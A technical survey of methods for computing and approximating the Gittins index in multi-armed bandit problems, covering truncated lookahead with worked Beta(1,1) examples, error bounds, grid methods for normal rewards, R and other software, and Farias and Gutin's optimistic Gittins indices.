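# Approximating the Gittins index: truncated lookahead, optimistic bounds and their accuracy

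## What the Gittins index is and why it is expensive to compute

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown at the start. The options are called arms and the choices pulls, after a gambler playing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each pull yields a random reward and information about that arm only. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) give the example of a clinical trial in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*. Patients with the same disease arrive one after another, and the doctor must choose one of several treatments for each, using the results so far. Always choosing the treatment with the best record is best for the current patient, but the doctor may then abandon a better treatment after a few unlucky early failures.

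The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, resolves this conflict exactly for one version of the problem. It gives each arm a number, and always pulling the arm with the highest number maximizes the expected reward when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The rule is easy to follow once the numbers are known, but they are hard to compute because each is the solution of a stopping problem that may have infinitely many states. Much research has therefore gone into substitutes that take less computation.

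### Beliefs, pulls and discounting

Suppose each pull either succeeds and pays 1 or fails and pays 0. The player does not know an arm's success probability but represents their belief about it with a probability distribution, usually a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and under Beta(1, 1) every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so the pair (a, b) contains everything the player knows about the arm. In bandit theory, this pair is the arm's state.

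A doctor is choosing among three treatments. The first is untried, so its state is Beta(1, 1), with mean 0.5. The second started from the same state and has since had four successes and two failures, so its state is Beta(5, 3), with mean 0.625. The third is an old treatment that long records show to work 65% of the time. If the doctor looks only at the means, they will prefer the old treatment and never try the untried one.

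Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the future matters. Discounting counts a reward now in full, multiplies the next one by a factor γ below 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. In *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, Katehakis and Derman (1985) interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the whole trial ends at any given time. The trial then lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds at γ = 0.99. A fixed payment of λ every round forever has the discounted value λ/(1 − γ).

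At γ = 0.9 the old treatment is therefore worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The doctor could instead try the new treatment, go back to the old one if it fails on either of its first two patients, and otherwise keep it for good. Two successes move the belief to Beta(3, 1), whose mean of 0.75 makes the new treatment worth 7.5 from then on. Averaged over the possible outcomes, this plan is worth about 6.63. Trying the new treatment is better than staying with the old one, even though the new one's mean is 0.15 lower, because the doctor can drop it early if it does badly and keep it if it does well.

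### The retirement option

The Gittins index measures this advantage. Peter Whittle's 1980 formulation takes one arm by itself and adds a single alternative, a fixed payment of λ per round. The player may pull the arm for as long as seems worthwhile and may retire on the fixed payment at any time. No rule is needed to make retirement permanent, because retiring brings no new information about the arm. If it was the right choice in one round, it is still right in the next.

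If λ is very low, the player should pull the arm, and if λ is very high, the player should retire at once. In between lies exactly one value at which the two are equally good, and that value is the Gittins index ν. Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, write the condition as an equation, in which the index is the λ that solves

λ/(1 − γ) = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ · λ/(1 − γ) ].

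The left side is the value of retiring now. On the right, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards from successive pulls, E is the expected value given the current belief, and τ is the number of pulls before retirement. The player decides when to retire using a stopping rule, which can depend on every success and failure so far, and the maximum is over all such rules.

Moving the last term to the left side and dividing gives a second form, which Gittins published in 1979:

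ν = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ].

The index is thus the highest reward per unit of discounted time that the arm can deliver under any stopping rule. For an arm with a known success rate, every stopping rule does equally well, so the index equals that rate. For an uncertain arm, the index is higher than the mean because the player can stop after poor results and continue after good ones.

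Katehakis and Derman tabulated the index for success-or-failure arms as a total discounted reward. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts it to a per-round figure. Their value for the flat belief Beta(1, 1) at γ = 0.9 is 7.028, so the per-round index is 0.703, compared with a mean of 0.5. This arm is a convenient test case for approximations because it is the simplest arm about which the player knows nothing.

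| Belief at γ = 0.9 | Mean | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), untried | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| Beta(2, 1), after one success | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Beta(1, 2), after one failure | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | 0.707 |
| Beta(5, 3) | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.500 | 0.504 |

Four of these beliefs have the same mean of 0.5, and their indices fall towards it as evidence accumulates and less remains to learn. Ranking the three treatments by index reverses their order by mean: the untried one has an index of 0.703, the one tried on six patients 0.700, and the old one 0.65. The index depends as much on the discount factor as on the belief. For the untried treatment, Katehakis and Derman's tables imply an index of 0.559 at γ = 0.5 and 0.621 at γ = 0.75.

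The table also shows how the stopping rule works. If the fixed payment is 0.703, the index of the untried arm, the player can start by pulling. After a failure the index is 0.500, so the player retires. After a success and then a failure it is 0.635, and the player again retires. After two successes and a failure it is 0.707, just above the payment, so the player continues. Computing the index of one state therefore requires knowing whether to pull or retire in the states that may follow it.

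### From one large problem to several small ones

Gittins and D. M. Jones proved in 1974 that these single-arm numbers solve the problem with many arms. In their tutorial *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) state a strong form of the theorem, in which a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an arm with the highest current index. Bradt and colleagues had found an index for a single success-or-failure arm in 1956, but the problem with several uncertain arms remained open. Scully and Terenin retell Whittle's recollection that a well-known researcher, asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that the problem "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

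This pessimism comes from the size of the joint problem. Dynamic programming, the general method for sequential decisions, works backwards from the future and computes a value for every situation the player might face. With several arms, a situation is a combination of beliefs, one for each arm. Within 100 pulls, one success-or-failure arm can reach 5,151 states, while three can reach about 1.7 billion combinations. In general, n arms with m states each have mⁿ joint states (Chakravorty and Mahajan). The theorem replaces the joint calculation with n calculations on m states each. It also keeps the work per round small, because a pull changes the belief about only one arm and leaves the other indices unchanged.

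This separation holds under restrictive conditions: the player pulls one arm at a time, the arms are independent, an arm's state changes only when the player pulls it, and the discount factor is constant. Farias and Gutin point out that even a seemingly minor change, such as replacing the constant discount factor with a fixed number of rounds, makes the index rule suboptimal.

### Exact answers for finite chains

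An arm with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them is a finite Markov chain with rewards, and exact algorithms for computing its indices have existed for decades. Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc published one in 1985 that finds the indices in order from largest to smallest. Chakravorty and Mahajan work through it on a four-state chain with rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.75.

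State 3 pays the most, 30, and no plan that starts there can average more than that, so its index is 30. To find the second-highest index, we assume that the player continues only while the chain is in state 3, and compute the ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time from each other state. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34, its expected time is 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6, and its ratio is 21.25. State 2 pays more at once but leads to state 3 with probability only 0.1, and its ratio is 19.8. State 1 is therefore second, with an index of 21.25. Repeating the step, with the player now continuing in states 1 and 3, gives an index of 20.37 for state 2, and one more repetition gives 13.24 for state 4.

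Each step of this method solves a system of linear equations from scratch, for a total of about (1/3)n⁴ arithmetic operations with n states. Later algorithms reuse the work of earlier steps. Niño-Mora (2007), in *A (2/3)n3 fast-pivoting algorithm for the Gittins index and optimal stopping*, reduced the count to (2/3)n³, the same as solving one system of n linear equations by ordinary elimination. For 1,000 states, that is about 670 million operations, compared with 330 billion for the 1985 method. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, made a further improvement, which Niño-Mora had thought unlikely. They grouped the updates so that fast matrix multiplication could do most of the arithmetic, and the number of operations then grows as n to the power 2.5286. Their program handles 1,000 states in under a second and 15,000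 states in under ten minutes. These times include a test required for the Whittle index, which generalizes the Gittins index to arms that change even when nobody pulls them.

For finite chains of moderate size, then, the computation is a solved problem.

### Why learning arms are harder

An arm the player is learning about is also a Markov chain, with beliefs as its states. This chain is infinite, because the player can always pull again and each pull of a success-or-failure arm leads to a new belief. The 1985 method cannot start on such a chain, because it begins with the state that has the highest expected reward. A long enough run of successes brings the mean arbitrarily close to 1, so no such state exists. Scully and Terenin write that for infinite chains computation "remains a significant challenge", and they consider the case of continuous states an important open problem.

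In practice, one cuts the chain off after N further pulls and replaces the rest with an estimate. The computation this takes is the product of several factors.

The first difficulty is the number of possible beliefs about the arm. After k pulls the arm may have had from 0 to k successes, which gives k + 1 possible states. Adding these up from the start to the Nth pull gives (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 states: 66 for ten pulls and 5,151 for a hundred. This growth is mild, but it depends on the reward having only two possible values. Katehakis and Derman note that their method extends to trials with more than two kinds of outcome, but it then needs one count per kind. With five kinds, there are about 97 million possible states over a hundred pulls.

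Normally distributed rewards are in principle harder to handle than success-or-failure rewards, because each pull can move the belief to any point on a continuous line. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, replaces the line with a grid. For an arm with one observation, a lookahead of 140 pulls and a grid spacing of 0.01 give about 42,000 states. The expected future value in each state is a sum over up to 301 grid points, compared with two outcomes for a success-or-failure arm. Edwards reduced the calculation to 12 seconds per index by skipping states whose answer follows from a neighbour's.

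Computing the index also requires a search for λ. The stopping problem can be solved only for a given retirement payment λ, and the index is the payment at which pulling and retiring are equally good. One therefore guesses a λ, solves the whole problem, checks whether pulling or retiring is better, and guesses again. If the search starts with the interval from 0.5 to 1 and halves it each time, finding the index of the untried arm to within 0.0001 takes 13 complete solutions.

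Katehakis and Derman avoided the search with a formulation due to Katehakis and Arthur Veinott. Instead of retiring, the player may reset the arm to its initial belief at any time, and the index is the best achievable value times 1 − γ. The equation for every later state then includes the value of the starting state, which itself depends on the later states, so one has to iterate until the values converge.

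The index takes more computation when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Rewards that arrive after N pulls carry a share γᴺ of the total weight. At γ = 0.9 that share drops below 1% after 44 pulls, and at γ = 0.99 only after 459. A lookahead of 44 pulls involves 1,035 states and one of 459 pulls involves about 106,000, so a tenfold longer effective horizon means roughly a hundredfold more states. A good estimate of the value beyond the cut-off reduces the depth required, but a discount factor closer to 1 still requires a deeper lookahead.

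These figures are manageable for a single index, and Edwards argues that the method's reputation for difficulty has put people off without good reason. Edwards's program computed the indices of 5,151 states of a success-or-failure arm, with a lookahead of 200 pulls and an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes on one processor. This is a strong argument for using the index with simple arms and moderate discount factors, where a player can compute all the indices beforehand. The argument is weaker where the belief has many dimensions, where the discount factor is very close to 1, or where it changes from round to round, because a table computed for one value of γ can't be used for another. Other methods also need very little computation. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, draws one random number from the belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Farias and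 Gutin judge that the Gittins index takes far more computation than Thompson sampling or any other rule in common use.

### Regret, and two meanings of "finite horizon"

Many of these competing policies are instead designed to maximize total undiscounted reward over T rounds. Regret is the expected reward a policy loses over those rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. Bayesian regret is the average of this loss over the prior, which describes the player's initial beliefs about the arms' success probabilities.

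The term "finite-horizon approximation" has two meanings in the literature, and both appear in Edwards's paper. In the first, the problem continues forever with discounting, but the calculation stops after N pulls. This gives a truncated index with truncation depth N. The truncated index is somewhat below the true index if one assumes that nothing more is learned after the cut-off, and it approaches the true index as N grows. In the second, the problem itself ends after a known number of rounds, usually without discounting. Its index, the finite-horizon Gittins index, depends on how many rounds are left, so the same belief has a different index in every round. Stopping the calculation at the end of the problem introduces no error, but the Gittins index theorem no longer guarantees that pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal.

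## Truncating the lookahead and the error it leaves

The accuracy of a truncated index depends on the truncation depth N and on the end value, the estimate that replaces everything after the cut-off. A short lookahead is accurate when the end value is good, and the most detailed published error figures understate how accurate.

### Calibration

Edwards uses a procedure called calibration, which tests one retirement payment λ at a time. The value of each state is measured relative to retiring, so retiring is worth 0 and the recursion is

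V(state) = max{ mean − λ + γ · E[V(next state)], 0 }.

The term mean − λ is the next pull's expected reward minus the fixed payment. The calculation starts from the states at depth N and works backwards to the present. If the value of the starting state is positive, pulling beats retiring and the index is above λ; if it is 0, the index is at or below λ.

Finding λ by bisection, the repeated halving described earlier, takes log₂((u − l)/ε) tests, rounded up, where l and u are lower and upper bounds on the index and ε is the accuracy required. Edwards's 2016 thesis, *Exploration and Exploitation in Bayes Sequential Decision Problems*, uses tighter starting bounds than 0.5 and 1. The lower bound comes from looking one pull ahead, and the upper bound from assuming that the first pull reveals the arm's true success rate. For the untried arm at γ = 0.9, these bounds are 0.636 and 0.760, which reduces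 the number of tests for an accuracy of 0.0001 from 13 to 11. Computing the bounds for 100 normal-reward states took about a hundredth of a second in the thesis, so they add almost no computing time.

The recursion needs a value for the states at depth N. Edwards assumes that the player learns nothing more from then on. The player then either pulls the arm forever, gaining mean − λ in every round, or retires:

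V at depth N = max(mean − λ, 0) / (1 − γ).

This formula gives the end value in round-N money, and the factor γ in each step of the recursion discounts it to the present. Edwards prints the end value with an extra factor γᴺ, which converts it to present money. That version is correct only if every earlier reward is also in present money and the recursion has no γ, as in the source file *R/bmab.R* of Edwards's software. Combining the printed end value with the recursion above discounts the end value twice. For the untried arm with N = 2, this mistake gives 0.671 instead of 0.681.

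### The untried arm by hand

Small lookahead depths can be worked out on paper. The starting belief is Beta(1, 1) and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so 1/(1 − γ) is 10.

With N = 1, a success leads to Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3, and a failure to Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3. For any λ between these means, the player continues after a success and retires after a failure. The value of pulling is then

0.5 − λ + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 × (2/3 − λ) = 3.5 − 5.5λ,

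which is zero at λ = 3.5/5.5 = 0.636. This is the knowledge-gradient index, which values only the information from the next pull. For success-or-failure arms it has a closed form and requires no search. With μ for the mean and H for γ/(1 − γ), the index of Beta(a, b) is

[ μ + Hμ(a + 1)/(a + b + 1) ] / (1 + Hμ).

With N = 2, the possible beliefs at the end are Beta(3, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1, 3), with means of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For λ between 0.5 and 0.75, only Beta(3, 1) is worth continuing, and its value is 10 × (0.75 − λ). One step earlier, Beta(2, 1) has a 2/3 chance of another success, so its value is

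2/3 − λ + 0.9 × (2/3) × 10 × (0.75 − λ) = 5.167 − 7λ.

After a first failure it is better to retire. The value of the first pull is therefore

0.5 − λ + 0.9 × 0.5 × (5.167 − 7λ) = 2.825 − 4.15λ,

which is zero at 0.681. The same arithmetic for greater depths gives the following values.

| Truncation depth N | Truncated index of Beta(1, 1), γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
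| 4 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.702 |
| Exact | 0.703 |

Ten pulls of lookahead, or 66 states, come within about 0.001 of the exact index.

Much of this accuracy comes from the end value. The simplest alternative is to end the problem after N pulls and count no later rewards. An arm that the player can pull at most three times has an index of only 0.583, compared with 0.695 when the player may also keep pulling forever based on the results of those three pulls.

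### Why the truncated index is a lower bound

The values in the table rise towards the exact index from below, and this is true in general. Assuming that nothing more is learned after N pulls is equivalent to making the player choose at that point between pulling forever and retiring forever. An unrestricted player could follow any of the same plans, so for every λ the restricted player does no better. Since the value of pulling falls as λ rises, the restricted player's value of pulling reaches zero at the same λ or a lower one, so the truncated index cannot exceed the Gittins index.

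The truncated index never falls as N increases. A player who must make a final choice after N + 1 pulls can follow any plan open to a player who must choose after N, by choosing one pull early and sticking to that choice. The truncated index converges to the Gittins index because discounting makes the distant future negligible.

The simplest bound on the remaining error comes from discounting. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after pull N total at most γᴺ/(1 − γ). Raising λ by some amount lowers the value of pulling by at least that amount, because the player makes at least one pull. The index error therefore cannot exceed γᴺ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and N = 20, this bound is 1.22, which is useless for an index between 0 and 1.

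Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, proved a tighter bound for a player who must retire after N pulls at the latest:

error ≤ γᴺ · E[ν(state after N pulls)] / (1 − γᴺ),

where ν is the Gittins index, counted as 0 if it is negative. Their theorem also covers a cut-off at a random time, such as the first time a reward falls outside a chosen range, which makes it usable for unbounded rewards. You-Gan Wang had derived a similar bound for a fixed N in *Error bounds for calculation of the Gittins indices* (1997), and worked it out for success-or-failure rewards, normal rewards, and a process in which the player searches for a reward above a target. The bound of Baas and colleagues also holds for the truncated index used here, because a player who may continue forever does at least as well as one who must retire. For success-or-failure rewards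 the index is at most 1, so the error is at most γᴺ/(1 − γᴺ). That is 0.14 at γ = 0.9 and N = 20, about a ninth of the simple bound but still far above the real error.

### Why the real error is much smaller

Edwards explains the gap by considering the player's state at depth N. If the player should retire there, the end value is exact. If the player should pull again, they have already pulled the arm N times, so the current mean is a good estimate of the true rate and there is little left to learn.

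For the untried arm with N = 10, few states contribute much error. There are eleven possible beliefs after ten pulls, one for each number of successes, and they would be equally likely if the player never retired. At Beta(11, 1) and Beta(10, 2), the means are 0.92 and 0.83, and further results would rarely change the decision to continue. At Beta(7, 5) and below, the mean is at most 0.58, and the player would retire with or without more lookahead. Only Beta(9, 3) and Beta(8, 4), with means of 0.75 and 0.67, are close enough to the index of 0.703 for later results to matter much. The player often retires before reaching them, and any loss there is discounted by a factor of 0.35.

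The simple bound is therefore a poor guide to the depth required. Edwards recommends finding the depth by experiment, increasing N for one state until the index stops changing.

### Edwards's convergence figures

Edwards published such an experiment for the untried arm, using N = 2,000 as the reference. The "remaining reward" columns contain the simple bound γᴺ/(1 − γ).

| N | Error, γ = 0.9 | Remaining reward, γ = 0.9 | Error, γ = 0.99 | Remaining reward, γ = 0.99 |
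|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00827 | 1.216 | 0.03738 | 81.8 |
| 60 | 0.00010 | 0.018 | 0.02825 | 54.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.01755 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.00557 | 13.4 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.00066 | 1.80 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.032 |

At γ = 0.9, looking ahead sixty pulls is enough for an error of 0.0001. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy requires between 500 and 600 pulls, according to the fuller table in the thesis. The errors are about 150 to 3,200 times smaller than the remaining reward.

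These errors are nevertheless too large for the method Edwards describes. The hand calculation above gives 0.697 at N = 4, an error of about 0.005. A deeper lookahead can't increase the error, so it cannot be 0.0083 at N = 20. At N = 10 the error is already about 0.0006, less than the 0.00086 the thesis reports for N = 40.

The mismatch is larger at γ = 0.99, where the exact index of the untried arm is 0.870. A plan that retires at the first failure and pulls forever after nine successes in a row earns 0.855 per unit of discounted time. The truncated index at N = 9 is therefore at least 0.855, and its error is at most 0.015. The table lists a larger error, 0.0176, at N = 100.

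Edwards most likely ran the experiment with an end value that gives too little weight to the distant future. At large N the printed errors shrink roughly in proportion to γᴺ, as an error in valuing the tail would. The thesis has the same figures as the 2019 paper, so they may come from an early version of the program. Choosing N from Edwards's table will give an index at least as accurate as the table states, and a much smaller N will often be enough.

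Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, calibrated over a grid of known success rates instead of bisecting. They recommend a lookahead of at least 100 pulls for four-figure accuracy when γ is 0.9 or less. For γ = 0.99 they used 750, because 0.99⁷⁵⁰ is below 0.001 and patients treated later have little weight. Each grid value then takes about 280,000 arithmetic operations. This depth is safe, but it is based on the discounted weight of later patients, which is much larger than their effect on the index.

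### Normally distributed rewards

When rewards are normally distributed with known variance, a belief is also normal, with mean μ and precision n (the reciprocal of its variance). The precision n roughly measures how many observations the belief rests on. Each reward has its own precision τ, so a table of indices would seem to need three dimensions, μ, n and τ, for every discount factor.

Two symmetries reduce this to one. If every reward rises by the same amount β and the retirement payment rises by β as well, each difference between them is unchanged. The player faces the same decisions as before, so the index rises by exactly β. Multiplying all rewards by a constant similarly multiplies the index by that constant. Together these give

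ν(μ, n, τ) = μ + (1/√τ) · ν(0, n/τ, 1).

The index only has to be calculated for arms with mean 0 and reward precision 1. The thesis gives this formula correctly, but the 2019 paper has μ/n in place of the first μ. An arm with τ = 0.1 and a starting precision of 1 uses the table entries for 10, 11, 12 and so on. The factor 1/√τ is then about 3.2, and it multiplies any error in the stored value, so noisy arms need a more accurate table.

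The shift property also holds outside discounted problems. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) proves it for a problem in which every pull has a fixed cost and the number of pulls is limited. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where the player takes the larger of the arm's mean and an outside reward, so raising both by β raises the result by β. If this holds at one stage, it also holds at the stage before, because the random change in the mean does not depend on its current value. A single one-dimensional table therefore works for arms with any mean.

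Each entry still requires solving a stopping problem on Edwards's grid, whose points are δ apart. The grid extends upwards from the starting mean by ξ standard deviations of the starting belief. The probability of moving to a grid point is the probability that the new mean falls within δ/2 of it.

Leaving out grid points below the starting mean causes no error. When the payment equals the index, the player is indifferent at the start between playing and retiring. Continuing from any later state with the same or a lower mean is worth less, because less remains to learn, so the player retires there whatever the exact mean. Above the top of the grid, Edwards assumes that the player learns nothing more.

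Too small an N or ξ makes the computed index too low, because it removes some of the player's chances to profit from good news. Too coarse a δ makes the index too high. Edwards does not explain why, but rounding the mean to a grid point adds some artificial spread to its future values, and a player who can retire after bad news benefits from spread.

Grid spacing has the largest effect on running time. Edwards varied it for an arm with n = 1 and τ = 1, keeping the other settings generous at N = 200 and ξ = 6.

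| Grid spacing δ | Overestimate, γ = 0.9 | Overestimate, γ = 0.99 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0011 | 0.0059 | 3 s |
| 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 | 7 s |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0007 | 24 s |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0002 | 89 s |

Near the bottom of the table, halving the spacing makes the calculation take almost four times as long, because there are twice as many states and twice as many possible successors to average over for each one.

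The depth N matters less. With 20 pulls, the error is 0.0001 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0084 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, it falls to 0.0002 with 100 pulls and to zero to four decimal places with 140. The error also falls as rewards become more precise. With N = 20 and γ = 0.99, the thesis reports errors of 0.046 for τ = 0.1, 0.0084 for τ = 1 and 0.0011 for τ = 10. When each observation is more informative, the player needs fewer of them before the assumption of no further learning causes little error.

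The error becomes negligible once the range ξ passes a threshold. At γ = 0.99, the 2019 program underestimates the index by 0.0109 with ξ = 2, by 0.0002 with ξ = 2.5, and by no measurable amount with ξ = 3. The thesis program still had an error of 0.0097 at ξ = 3 and needed ξ = 5. The 2019 program probably does better because it handles means above the grid differently. The thesis program gave all of them the value of the top grid point, which is too low, whereas the 2019 program averages over where they fall.

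With N = 140, δ = 0.01 and ξ = 3, Edwards reports an accuracy better than three decimal places for every γ up to 0.99. Each index took the 12 seconds mentioned earlier to compute with these settings. Edwards also concludes that normal rewards need a shorter lookahead than success-or-failure rewards, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison relies on the inflated errors for the untried arm. At γ = 0.9 and N = 10, the thesis gives an error of 0.0012 for normal rewards with τ = 1, and the hand calculation for the untried arm gives an error of about 0.0006.

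The method depends on the two symmetries. Edwards expects the most difficulty when beliefs have several continuous parameters and no such symmetries to reduce their number, because a grid in each dimension multiplies the number of states.

### One state at a time or a whole block

A policy needs the index of every state an arm may reach, and there are two ways to compute them all. The state method runs a separate bisection for each state. The block method, from the textbook by Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber, steps through an increasing sequence of payments λ. At each step it solves the stopping problem for the whole block of states and assigns the current λ as the index of each state where retirement is preferable for the first time.

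The block method reuses its work across states, but the step between payments limits its accuracy. Ten times more accuracy requires ten times as many steps, whereas bisection needs only three or four more tests. The thesis compares the two methods on success-or-failure arms observed up to 100 times, with a lookahead of 200 pulls. At an accuracy of 0.001, the block method took 132 seconds and the state method 192. At 0.0001, they took 1,354 and 355 seconds respectively.

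The state method is fast partly because it uses neighbouring results as starting bounds. Another success raises an arm's index and another failure lowers it, so indices already computed for similar beliefs narrow the next search. Without these bounds, the computation would have taken 536 seconds instead of 355. The state method is also easy to spread over several processors. Edwards suggests giving each processor a sequence of states that differ only in the number of failures, so it can still use its own earlier results as bounds.

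### Computing in advance or during play

The player can also compute indices online, only when they are needed, which avoids work on states that never occur. Even for the arm just pulled, a full calculation is often unnecessary, because the player only has to know whether its index has fallen below that of the runner-up. The quick lower and upper bounds are sometimes enough to settle this. For success-or-failure arms, no calculation is needed after a success, because the best arm remains the best. Edwards calls this the stay-on-the-winner rule.

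For most uses Edwards still prefers to compute the table in advance, because simulations revisit the same states and even a few seconds per decision is too slow in many applications. The table can be finite, since after enough pulls the belief is so narrow that the mean, or a simple formula, is a good substitute for the index. The player can interpolate for states between entries because the index rises with the mean and falls with the amount of evidence behind it. Interpolating between discount factors also works, but becomes less accurate as γ approaches 1.

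A stored table is particularly convenient in a clinical trial. Villar and colleagues point out that a single table serves every treatment with the same kind of outcome. The doctors don't have to fix the number of treatments beforehand, and they can add a new one partway through without any recalculation.

Using the same truncation depth for every entry has another advantage. Truncation makes every index slightly too low, so the errors partly cancel when the player compares arms. Only the ranking of the indices affects which arm the player pulls, and a wrong ranking is likely only between arms with nearly equal indices, where pulling the wrong arm loses little reward.

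### Software

Edwards wrote the R package *gittins* because no easy-to-use program for these indices existed. Its documentation, *Gittins*, describes functions for a single success-or-failure arm and a single normal-reward arm, and versions of both that fill a whole table. The user supplies the belief, the discount factor, the depth N and the desired accuracy, and for normal rewards also δ and ξ. The accuracy setting controls only the bisection and does not reduce the error from too small an N, so it is worth repeating a calculation with a larger N.

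Another R package, RARtrials, provides tools for adaptive clinical trials and includes index tables for success-or-failure outcomes. Its developers generated the tables with *gittins*, using a depth of 100 for discount factors up to 0.7 and 1,000 for 0.99 and 0.995. These depths are generous, but the developers only had to compute the tables once. For continuous outcomes, the package extrapolates from the tables in the textbook by Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber.

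Users of other languages have fewer choices. A Julia package from 2023 covers success-or-failure, normal and general discrete arms. A Python library on PyPI computes indices for arms with a finite number of states. To use it for a learning arm, the user must first cut off the chain of beliefs and assign a value at the cutoff.

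## Optimistic upper bounds that assume early full information

A truncated index is too low because the calculation assumes that the player stops learning at the cut-off. Farias and Gutin instead assumed that the player learns the arm's true mean at the cut-off. The resulting index, which they called the optimistic Gittins index, is never below the exact one. They published it in a short conference paper in 2016 and a longer article with the same title in 2022. Computing the index with a lookahead of K pulls, OGI(K), takes about as much work as computing a truncated index of the same depth, and OGI(1) only requires solving one equation.

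### The definition

The player again has one arm and a fixed payment of λ per round. They must pull at least once and may then retire on λ after any pull. If they are still playing after K pulls, they learn the arm's true mean R, and from then on they receive the larger of R and λ in every round. OGI(K) is the λ at which this offer is worth exactly as much as retiring at once. Farias and Gutin write it as the solution of

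λ/(1 − γ) = max over 1 ≤ τ ≤ K of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ · L/(1 − γ) ],

where L is λ if τ is less than K and the larger of R and λ if τ equals K. Without the limit K and the reward for reaching it, this is the equation for the exact index.

R is the arm's long-run mean, distributed according to the player's belief, such as Beta(a, b). A reviewer of the 2016 paper by Farias and Gutin warned that a reader could mistake R for a single reward, and that the resulting algorithm might perform terribly. For the untried arm at γ = 0.9 and K = 1, this mistake gives an index of 0.909 instead of 0.760.

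The calculation is otherwise the same as for a truncated index. The recursion still works backwards through the beliefs the player may reach, and only the end value differs. Writing (x)⁺ for the larger of x and 0, the two end values, measured relative to retiring, are

truncated: (E[R] − λ)⁺ / (1 − γ)

optimistic: E[(R − λ)⁺] / (1 − γ).

Suppose the player reaches Beta(2, 2) at the cut-off with λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. The mean of 0.5 is below λ, so in the truncated calculation the player retires and the end value is 0. But the true rate has a 35% chance of being above 0.6. A player who learns the rate can continue only in those cases, which gives an optimistic end value of 0.51.

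### Why the index is an upper bound

The exact value of an end state lies between the truncated and optimistic end values. The truncated value is a lower bound, as the previous section explained. For the upper bound, a player who knows R gains R − λ in each round they pull and 0 in each round after retiring, so no plan can earn more than (R − λ)⁺ per round. A player who doesn't know R has fewer plans to choose from, so they can earn at most E[(R − λ)⁺] per round on average. That the optimistic value is at least as large as the truncated one also follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average).

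Larger end values make pulling more attractive at every earlier state, so the player will turn down a higher payment. OGI(K) is therefore at least as high as the Gittins index.

The same reasoning shows that OGI(K) never increases with K. A player who learns R after three pulls can do everything in the fourth round that a player who learns it after four pulls can do, and has better information when choosing. The 2016 paper proved only that every OGI(K) is an upper bound. The 2022 article added that the sequence never increases and converges to the Gittins index.

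### One pull of lookahead

With K = 1, the player pulls once, earns E[R] on average, and then receives the larger of R and λ forever. This is worth as much as retiring at once when

λ/(1 − γ) = E[R] + γ/(1 − γ) · E[max(R, λ)].

The larger of R and λ equals R + (λ − R)⁺. Substituting this and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the one-step equation:

λ = E[R] + γE[(λ − R)⁺].

Rearranging it shows what the player is weighing:

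λ − E[R] = γ/(1 − γ) · E[(R − λ)⁺].

The left side is the player's expected loss in the round of the pull, which is the fixed payment given up minus the arm's expected reward. The right side is the expected gain from learning the true mean, which is the average amount by which it exceeds λ, collected in every later round. E[(R − λ)⁺] is called expected improvement and is widely used in Bayesian optimization, where a computer searches for the best setting of an expensive process. It also defines the index in the Pandora's box problem, which Scully and Terenin use to introduce the Gittins index. In that problem, the player pays to open boxes with unknown prizes, and a box's index is the prize at which expected improvement equals the cost of opening. OGI(1) treats an arm as such a box, assuming that one pull reveals its true mean.

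For the untried arm, R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so E[(λ − R)⁺] is λ²/2. The one-step equation becomes the quadratic λ = 1/2 + γλ²/2, whose solution is

λ = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

At γ = 0.9, this is 0.760, which Edwards uses as the initial upper bound for the bisection. The formula equals 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), so the index approaches 1 slowly as the effective horizon grows. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.909 and the exact index is 0.870.

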